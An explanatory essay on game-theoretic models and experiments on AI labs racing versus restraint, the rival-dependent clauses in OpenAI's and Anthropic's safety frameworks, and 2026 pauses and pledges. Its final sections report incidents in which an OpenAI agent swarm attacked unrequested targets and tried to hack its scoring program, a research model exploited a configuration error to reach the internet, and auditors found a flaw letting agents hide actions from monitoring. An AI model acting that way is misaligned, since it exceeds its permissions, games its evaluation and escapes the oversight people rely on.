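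Conditional restraint does better in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, where a lead does not settle the contest. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader stops once it is far enough ahead of safety knowledge. A firm that breaks away can therefore expect its rival to follow, which increases the danger for both. This threat weakens if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but the racing equilibrium can survive even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop new capabilities.

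### Sanctions and rewards between labs

Since conditional safety fails in a short race, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe labs change their rivals' speed. A punishing lab is always safe, but after its rival has raced, it gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. A rewarding lab instead speeds up a safe rival, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

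Punishment can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the racer. If both stop completely, neither wins the prize, and a racer gains nothing from meeting a punisher. The outcome then depends only on how much two safe labs earn together compared with two racing labs, so punishers prevail over racers whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s. This range covers the whole dilemma zone. A weaker sanction works in only part of the zone. By the paper's formulas, taking away three quarters of the racer's speed lowers the boundary at s = 1.5 from 0.78 to about 0.56.

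If a sanction slows the punisher slightly and the racer a lot, the punisher can win the prize. For example, losses of 0.3 and 1.0 reduce their speeds to 0.7 and 0.5. Labs then choose safety even when the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation because the labs would earn more by racing.

Rewards avoid this problem, but they spread less easily. A safe lab that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than one that gives them, so rewarding labs remain rare. They can still help by displacing racers before other safe labs displace the rewarding labs. A reward that adds 3 to the rival's speed and lowers the giver's by 1.5 reduces the boundary for displacing racers from 0.78 to 0.44. In most cases, though, punishment reduces racing at least as much. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is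 clearly high.

The paper's recommendation assumes that a lab can slow a rival substantially without an outside authority. Withholding cooperation would do little to slow a lab that is already ahead and needs no help. The paper tests its results at a higher intensity of selection and with detection added, but it models only races between two labs.

### Voluntary commitments

In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, two labs can agree before the race to be safe. The agreement holds only if both sign. A lab that signs and then races can face a sanction, but a lab that never signed cannot. This gives five strategies:

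| Strategy | If both labs sign | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Safe signer | safe | races |
| Punishing signer | safe, and sanctions a cheat | races |
| Cheat | races | races |
| Safe non-signer | never signs | safe |
| Racing non-signer | never signs | races |

When sanctions are efficient, non-signers that race prevail at low risk, signers that punish prevail at intermediate risk, and non-signers that develop safely prevail at high risk. In nearly every case, labs therefore end up doing whatever earns them the most.

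A signer that meets a racing non-signer also races from the first round, so it does not fall behind as a conditionally safe lab does while finding out whether its rival will be safe. If we leave out cheats, safe non-signers and the cost of signing, two signers earn 1 each (in units of B/(2W)), while any pair that includes a racing non-signer earns s(1 − p_r) each. Signing is therefore better whenever 1 > s(1 − p_r), which is also the condition under which the labs do better if all are safe than if all race.

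The agreement is weakest against cheats, the labs that sign it and then break it. A sanction that cuts both labs' speed by 1.0 stops the punisher, but the cheat continues at 0.5 and can still finish, so some cheats survive in the simulations. Results are similar when an outside institution punishes cheats instead. Han and colleagues also find the same pattern when labs copy successful strategies much more or less readily, and when safe signers stay safe without an agreement.

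They do not test races among more than two labs, although they expect the same qualitative results. This may be too optimistic, because a lab in the pairwise model can be safe against a rival that signed a pact and race against one that did not, while a real lab with one main development programme has to choose one approach for all its rivals. Five such labs might need a pact that takes effect only if all of them sign.

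Suppose that signing this pact has a small cost. A single mistaken refusal can end the pact, because it then fails and the other labs no longer want to bear the cost of signing. Restoring it takes four mistakes, because a lab wants to sign only if its four rivals do. If all mistakes are equally likely, the labs would therefore spend most of their time without a pact. Under logit choice the result can be the opposite, because signing a failed pact loses a lab very little, so labs often make that mistake. The pact then prevails if its benefit to each lab is more than five times the cost of signing. Keeping the cost of signing again low after a failure may be as important as punishing labs that leave.

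### Ethics guidelines as a commons

Many AI principles carry no sanctions. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, ask when people would follow such principles anyway. The players are 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories or university departments. Each can follow a norm at a cost c, expressed as a share of what they have. If too few members of a group follow it, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a share m of what they have. The researchers copy each other under the pairwise imitation rule, with an intensity of selection of 5 and a mistake rate of 10%.

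This is neither the running game nor a race. A researcher who follows the norm makes a difference only if the group is exactly one short of its quota. Following it therefore has the higher expected payoff if

(chance of being one short) × r × m > c

In a group of five with a quota of three, the chance that the other four members fall exactly one short of the quota is at most 37.5%. In a group of 20 with a quota of ten, the chance that the other 19 fall exactly one short is at most about 18%. The same norm can therefore be worth following in a small group but not in a large one.

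In many cases, the population has two stable states, one where nobody follows the norm and one where some people do while others free-ride on them. If the quota is high, the population may spend almost no time in the second state, even though it is stable once reached. Everyone follows the norm only in rare circumstances. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend small, decentralised groups, voluntary participation, low costs and a few modest demands at a time.

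The advice to divide the industry into small groups depends on each group suffering only from its own failures. A careful laboratory can then do well while a careless one suffers, and others copy the careful one. If one laboratory's accident harms the whole industry, small groups still cannot control their own risk. The advice therefore suits norms on matters such as documentation or data privacy better than it suits preventing a global disaster.

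LaCroix and Mohseni report that their qualitative results hold for any positive mistake rate short of complete randomness and any finite intensity of selection. This is plausible for the effects of cost, risk and group size on whether following the norm is beneficial. The share of time the population spends in each of two stable states is more sensitive to both settings. A mistake rate of 10% is also far from the rare-mistake limit used in the other models.

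They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, since people respond to the risk they perceive. This is plausible in a model where ignoring the norm saves money but produces nothing of value. In Han's models, however, racing brings benefits sooner, so labs would lose some of those benefits if a low risk were exaggerated. The more a disaster would harm outsiders, the narrower the range of risk levels at which that loss should count against caution.

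## Experiments with people and language models

Stochastic stability assumes that groups settle into a convention and stay there, and that enough deviations can move them out of it. Laboratory experiments have studied both assumptions in simple coordination games. An experiment on the AI race itself appeared in 2026, and the two researchers who ran it have repeated it with a larger team, using language models as the players.

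### How group size affects coordination

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a classic experiment in which each subject chooses an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Everyone earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If all choose 7, they earn $1.30 each, and if all choose 1, they earn $0.70 each. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same level, whichever level that is. Disaster prevention would have a similar structure if the least careful lab set the risk for everyone.

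In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort soon fell to 1 and stayed there. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached an effort of 7.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. Choosing an effort of 7 instead of 1 earns a player 60 cents more if everyone else also chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone else chooses 1. So 7 is the better choice only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. This means a player in a pair needs to be just over 50% sure of one other person, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14. If 1 and 7 were the only options, a single mistake would end the high-effort convention in a group of any size. Ending the low-effort convention would take one mistake in a pair but 14 in a group of 15.

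Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out that traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain which equilibria the subjects reached. An adaptive account based on Maynard Smith's work on evolutionary stability fits the results closely. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) uses the same experiments to compare the leading theories of equilibrium selection. The subjects knew the payoffs and were uncertain only about each other's choices, so this uncertainty was enough to keep large groups at the worst equilibrium.

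### Stag hunts with the same threshold

In Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, groups of eight subjects played a two-option coordination game for 75 rounds, with a new random partner each time. There were three versions of the game. The payoff-dominant option always paid 45 if the partner chose it too and 0 otherwise, while the payoffs of the risk-dominant option varied:

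| Version | Risk-dominant option against the payoff-dominant one | Against itself | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large premium | 35 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Medium premium | 40 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Small premium | 42 | 12 | 0.8 |

The premium is how much more the best reply pays than the other option. At any mix of partners, it is more than three times as large in the first version as in the third. With uniform mistakes, the three versions should lead to the same long-run outcome because they have the same threshold. But subjects moved to the risk-dominant option faster and more often when the premium was larger, as they would if larger losses made mistakes less common.

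The versions also differ in how much the payoff from the risk-dominant option varies. It varies by only 5 in the first version, which makes income nearly certain, but by 30 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the effect of this variation from that of the premium. Changing how widely one option's payoffs varied relative to the other's sharply affected how often subjects chose the risk-dominant option, while changing the premium alone had no effect. This counts against logit choice, in which only the expected loss from a mistake matters, and supports models that include attitudes to risk. Later stag hunt experiments have had mixed results, so risk dominance is better treated as a tendency than as a law of behaviour.

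### Committed minorities

These experiments mostly show how a group arrives at a convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how a group abandons one. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Both partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Subjects saw only their partner's choice and did not know how large the group was, but every group soon agreed on one name.

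The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and an average of 6% of the ordinary subjects were using the new name by the end. In the other five, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority of the ordinary subjects in every group adopted the new name. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name won a majority only in the group with the extra one.

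Both names paid the same, so a subject should switch only after meeting the new name in about half of recent rounds. A committed quarter of the group was still enough because each subject responded to a small sample of rounds, as in Young's adaptive play. Centola and colleagues estimate that subjects responded to about their last 12 meetings, a rule that correctly predicts 80% of choices. If a quarter of the group is committed, about 5% of people with a 12-round memory will have met the new name at least six times by chance. Some of them switch, which makes the next person more likely to meet it. In a large population, this process keeps going if the committed share is above about 24% and stops after a few converts if the share is lower.

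The required share would change with the payoffs. With the payoffs of the running game and the same 12-round memory, committed racers could overturn a large safe population if they made up about 10% of it, while committed safe players would need to make up about 43% of a racing one. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, partly because people can be emotionally attached to an established convention. Their experiment also did not test whether groups favour the better convention, since neither name was better.

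### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes much closer to the game between labs. It uses a version of the race in rounds from Han's earlier models. Two participants each run a company and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round without seeing the other's current choice. A safe choice moves the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Each round also pays a small amount:

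| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, or both get 50 if they are level. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, but a loser faces no such risk. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

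The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Average unsafe play was 64.0% in treatments with a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

The results supported neither of the main predictions registered before the experiment. The first was that participants would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but there was almost no difference. The second was that participants who took more risks in a separate gambling task would be more unsafe in the race, but they were not.

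The experimenters added the 10% treatment after seeing the early results. Unsafe play was significantly higher there than in the other two treatments, but differences in when participants were recruited and where they came from weaken this comparison. The 10% participants were recruited in a later round, and 67 of the 97 were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% treatment. The differences between treatments were not significant in the regressions, which controlled for nationality and other variables.

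### Responding to the rival and to the score

The paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. Among participants whose own last choice was safe, the odds of an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice was unsafe. Participants who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make unsafe choices later.

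The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, a larger lead instead went with slightly more unsafe play.

Even the estimated response to the rival depends on the method. When a second regression accounts for each pair's general tendency towards unsafe play, the effect of the rival's last choice falls by about half for participants who had just been safe, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the original pattern may therefore reflect differences between pairs. According to the paper, its estimates are associations and do not isolate what one choice causes.

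### What theory predicts for this race

If each company had to be always safe or always unsafe, the race would reduce to a two-option game like the running one. Two safe companies would earn 59 each on average, and a safe company facing an unsafe one would earn 5.4. The other payoffs depend on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Threshold p* | Prediction | Observed unsafe play |
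|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | none | unsafe is dominant | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 0.68 | unsafe is risk-dominant | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.03 | safe is risk-dominant | 56.4% |

The 60% treatment is almost the same as the running game, with a threshold of 0.68 instead of 0.67. In the 90% treatment, a company should choose safety if it thinks there is even a 3% chance that its rival will. This change favours safety nearly as strongly as any change in payoffs could, yet participants behaved almost exactly as they did at 60%.

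Participants mostly mixed safe and unsafe choices, which the two-option version leaves out, so this may not be the clear failure of risk dominance that it looks like. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a rival is unsafe in a random 56% of rounds. An always-safe company almost always loses and earns about 7. An always-unsafe company almost always wins but usually suffers a setback, so it earns about 12. A company that mixes at the same rate as its rival earns about 30. Always choosing safety was therefore a poor response to the play that participants faced, although two always-safe companies would have earned nearly twice as much as two that mixed.

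### The four-strategy model

The paper interprets its results with an evolutionary model that adds two strategies. One is the conditionally safe strategy from Han's earlier models. The other, which the paper calls "Conditionally Antisocial Safe", starts with an unsafe choice and then copies the rival's previous choice.

Once aggressive starters exist, always-safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against an always-safe company, an aggressive starter is unsafe once and safe after that, so it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of a setback is only about 12% on average, because it was unsafe in just one round. It earns about 97, while being safe throughout would earn it 59.

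Conditionally safe companies can defend themselves better. If one meets an aggressive starter, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns being unsafe. The aggressive starter wins only if the number of rounds is odd, and it is unsafe in about half of them. Two conditionally safe companies earn 59 each. The aggressive starter earns slightly more than that when the maximum risk is 60% (about 61) and much less when it is 90% (about 46).

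At 90%, a conditionally safe company also does better against an always-unsafe company than another always-unsafe company does. It falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, but because it loses, it cannot suffer a setback and keeps the 16.6 it earns from the rounds. An always-unsafe company facing another earns 6.8. This makes conditional safety the only equilibrium strategy at 90%, whereas at 10% and 60% the equilibria consist of unsafe play. The result depends on the rule that setbacks affect only winners, and a real lab would not escape a disaster by falling slightly behind.

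Adding these strategies therefore doesn't remove the predicted jump. With strong selection, the model gives 98.0% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 1.9% at 90%, according to the reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The model comes close to the human data only with much more noise. Its best fit has a selection intensity β of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05.

A player adopts a strategy at random in 5% of revisions. The experimenters fixed this mutation rate before looking for the best β. At β = 0.01, a player has only a 62% chance of copying a rival who earns 50 more, compared with 50% if payoffs made no difference. At the stronger setting of β = 2, the chance is 98% even if the rival earns just 2 more.

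The fit is less impressive when compared with the model's results under no selection, where all four strategies are equally common on average and exactly half of all choices are unsafe. The human figures, between 56% and 64%, are not far from that, so a model with a little selection can match them because it is close to random choice. With so much noise, all four strategies are usually present at once, so the population has no convention for rare mistakes to select.

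### Why one short race cannot test long-run selection

Each participant played a single race against one rival, usually over about nine rounds. Participants never saw how other pairs had fared, so they could not copy strategies that had earned more. The model's process of imitation and mutation did not take place in the experiment, but it describes where the participants' habits might have come from.

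The pairs also did not begin with a convention, and a nine-round race between strangers is too short for them to settle into one, let alone leave it. The experiment therefore shows how people start to behave under racing incentives, which matters if early behaviour determines where a group ends up, but it cannot show which convention would last.

A better test would keep the same group together for many races and let its members see each other's results. Some groups could start with a history of safety and others with a history of racing. The stag hunt experiments show that 75 rounds are feasible, which would give 375 choices from five subjects. At a 5% mistake rate, the five-lab chain takes about 222 revisions on average to go from all-safe to a racing majority, so researchers could often observe a collapse in an experiment of that length. A recovery takes about 1,690 revisions on average,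 so most groups would finish before recovering. Changing the payoffs so that collapse and recovery both take fewer mistakes would make them easier to compare.

The laboratory race has two players, no regulator and no communication. A setback affects only the company that was unsafe, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more careful if their choices endangered their rivals or the public.

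### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how language models play this race. Its main comparison covered seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the game software calculated progress and payoffs.

A language model can give a valid answer without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested comprehension. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. These results are a reason for caution about using language models in these experiments, but Qwen was not one of the seven models that played the race, so they do not show how well those models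 understood it.

The same small model was also sensitive to how the game was presented. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its unsafe play from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same rules with different stories. The story affected the model's choices when P meant safe but not when Q did. The model failed the comprehension test for that version, so its choices there are not evidence of strategic reasoning.

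The paper reports unsafe play at each risk level for five of the seven models. The human row excludes the first round, so the comparison with the models is approximate.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-strategy model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
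| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of the five shows the predicted jump. The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded. Over the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 played unsafe 33% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 22% of the time. Opus almost always played unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall average implies that it also mostly played safe at 60%, where unsafe is risk-dominant. We would expect this from a player who looks for the payoff-dominant equilibrium and trusts its rival to do the same, but simple aversion to the stated risk would also produce it.

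GPT-5.4 nano's average is close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers grouped the sequences of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5 nano's races followed just three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Sonnet did next, while GPT-5 nano's choices depended more on who was ahead.

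Instructions had a much larger effect than payoffs. The researchers told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, choices in the gambling task were almost unrelated to unsafe play. These results measure different things, since the task records a person's existing attitude to risk, while the description is an instruction to the model. If a lab used a language model to make such decisions, the wording of the model's instructions could matter more than the lab's incentives.

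The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. The two-player samples are also small, with ten races at each risk level for each of the five models in the table.

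Because each model played only against copies of itself, the experiment does not show how different models would adapt to each other. Copies that receive the same instructions and see the same score are likely to depart from their usual choice at the same time. If several labs relied on the same model for advice, a flaw in it could be a common shock to all of them.

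## What AI developers' safety commitments have done

The evidence on how AI developers respond to one another comes from the safety commitments they have published, how they have revised them, and what they did after accidents in 2026. This evidence is observational, because nobody can rerun the AI industry with different payoffs, as experimenters can with a laboratory game.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

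A frontier safety framework is a document in which a lab lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it will put in place before building or releasing such a model. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

Labs have borrowed from each other's safety frameworks. OpenAI's criteria for deciding which risks to track draw partly on Meta's framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, according to footnotes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Copying a document takes little effort, so the spread of frameworks is only weak evidence that more demanding safety practices have spread too.

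Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months. That is close to the quarterly revisions assumed for the five labs, although most of the changes had nothing to do with choosing between safety and racing. Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran other tests without some standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and in one area did not design its tests to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

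In the five-lab chain, a lab that slips either returns to its old practice or stays away from it. Anthropic partly changed the standard instead. Its reasons may have been good, since it argues that the short interval led to rushed tests, but many such changes could move an industry from safety to racing without any lab making a recognisable mistake. Anthropic was also reviewing itself.

The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations that it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic describes the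 reason as a collective action problem. If one lab pauses while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the lab that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

A lab in the running game that expects its rivals to race would reason in almost the same way. Anthropic added, however, that the situation had not yet arisen and only looked likely. Players in the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model respond to what others are doing now, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of what it thought others might do later. When developers act on such expectations, a convention can weaken before any of them has broken it.

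Anthropic had always intended its earlier policy to be what it calls a living document, and a lab that can rewrite its own policy is not committed in the way the model assumes. Rivals who had noticed this would have lost less when the wording changed. Giving up the policy would have mattered a great deal if it had made Anthropic a lab that was always safe, because one such lab among five raises the share of time with a safe majority from 5% to about half in the running game.

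Anthropic's new policy is less binding overall than the previous one, but its stricter reporting rules give outsiders more information. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it must seek outside review when a report on a sufficiently capable model leaves out important information.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both contain clauses that make the company's conduct depend on what its competitors do. The table paraphrases these conditions from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

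| Clause | What the company must know about rivals | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "marginal risk" | One developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its own safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic, when in the lead | No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | All competitors at this level can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Matches or exceeds them, with delays if necessary |
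| Anthropic, "general upleveling" | One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI's clause looks like a best reply with a very high threshold, because a single careless rival can trigger it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. But the clause is more restrictive than a plain permission to race. OpenAI "could" adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

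The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but it does not set a minimum level of safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and all labs but one follow this rule. If that lab cuts its safeguards from 10 to 5, the others may go down to 6, and if it then cuts them to 3, the others may go down to 4. The clause also has no rule for restoring the old safeguards once the careless lab improves.

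The condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as a race spreads. When one dangerous system is already available to anyone who wants it, a second may add little to the danger. Each racer thus makes it easier for the next lab to justify racing, which is how a race sustains itself in a coordination game. OpenAI's advisers also consider the risk that other companies' systems already pose, among other factors, when they make ordinary decisions about whether a system's safeguards are sufficient. Unlike the special clause, these decisions do not require a public acknowledgement.

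Anthropic's clause on careful competitors also has a threshold of 100%, since it obliges Anthropic to delay only if all its rivals are safe. In the running game, a lab would choose safety if three of its four rivals did. If five labs followed only the clause's rule and raced whenever its condition was not met, one mistake would start a race and ending it would take four, so they would race almost all the time.

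That reading would be unfair, because the clause lists cases where Anthropic must delay and leaves it free to choose in all others. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the same commitments and adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The policy therefore specifies what Anthropic does when every rival is safe, but the long-run prediction depends on what it would do when only some are.

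The clause that applies when Anthropic leads has no counterpart in the running game, where no lab is ahead. It is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which a leader stops once it is far enough ahead of safety knowledge. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead, so if Roussel and colleagues are right that rivals are most tempted to sprint when they are almost level, the promise would lapse just when restraint is hardest to maintain.

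"General upleveling" requires only one rival to act, but it covers only safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for that rival. Together, the clauses allow light safety measures to spread from a single lab, while a burdensome delay requires either a clear lead or everyone's agreement. A light measure could still lead to a stricter one, as the partial standard did in the three-option game, if adopting it made the stricter measure less risky to adopt alone.

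The two companies also treat missing information in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic has to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell. Suppose a lab has four rivals, all of them careful, and a 90% chance of getting strong evidence of this for each one. Its chance of getting that evidence for all four is only 66%, though its chance of getting it for at least three is 95%. With nine careful rivals, the chance of getting it for all of them falls to 39%.

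Secrecy therefore releases Anthropic from a duty to be safe but does not permit OpenAI to race. Better evidence about what labs do would strengthen Anthropic's clause, and it could strengthen or weaken OpenAI's safeguards, depending on what the labs were doing.

### Incidents, pauses and pledges in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program scoring them. Ball (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that two developments, this incident and the growing use of AI systems to build their successors, changed the mind of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the speed of AI development.

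In the same month, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gathered 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge that labs may need ways to coordinate.

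Common knowledge matters more in a coordination game than in a prisoner's dilemma. If five labs in a coordination game all privately wanted to be safe but each expected the others to race, learning what the others wanted could be enough to change their behavior. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by racing. But the signatories also asked for technical and governance tools, which players in a prisoner's dilemma would also want, to enforce an agreement, so the letter is compatible with both games.

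Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

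On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. It proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an understanding with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else, and the access it promised is permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

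On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that independent evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

This looks more like a group of labs moving together than a series of separate mistakes. If four of the five labs in the running game became safe on the same day, each would have three safe rivals and earn 7.5 instead of the 4 it earned in a race. None would then want to go back, and the fifth would soon follow. In an industry of ten labs, four would not be enough, because each would have only three safe rivals out of nine. Seven labs would have to move together.

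The number of relevant rivals is disputed. Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy a year or two for safety research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so labs in one country probably cannot achieve it alone. On this view, counting only the leading American labs makes a safety convention look much easier to establish than it is.

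Endorsing restraint also doesn't mean that a lab has changed its conduct, since even a lab that intends to race has a reason to praise restraint. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Ball quotes Amodei admitting that Anthropic chooses what its own reports include and omit. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that evaluators inside the company could check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow, and he expects this to make voluntary agreements between labs work better.

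Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. At the end of September, six companies, including Meta, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his first step across the industry.

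### What held from October to December

Outside inspection has lasted best so far. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems conducted earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review shows that outside inspectors can discover things about a lab that its rivals could not see, but not yet that inspectors can establish whether a lab is safe.

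A slower pace has been harder to confirm. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with one of these steps, a delay in training. According to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

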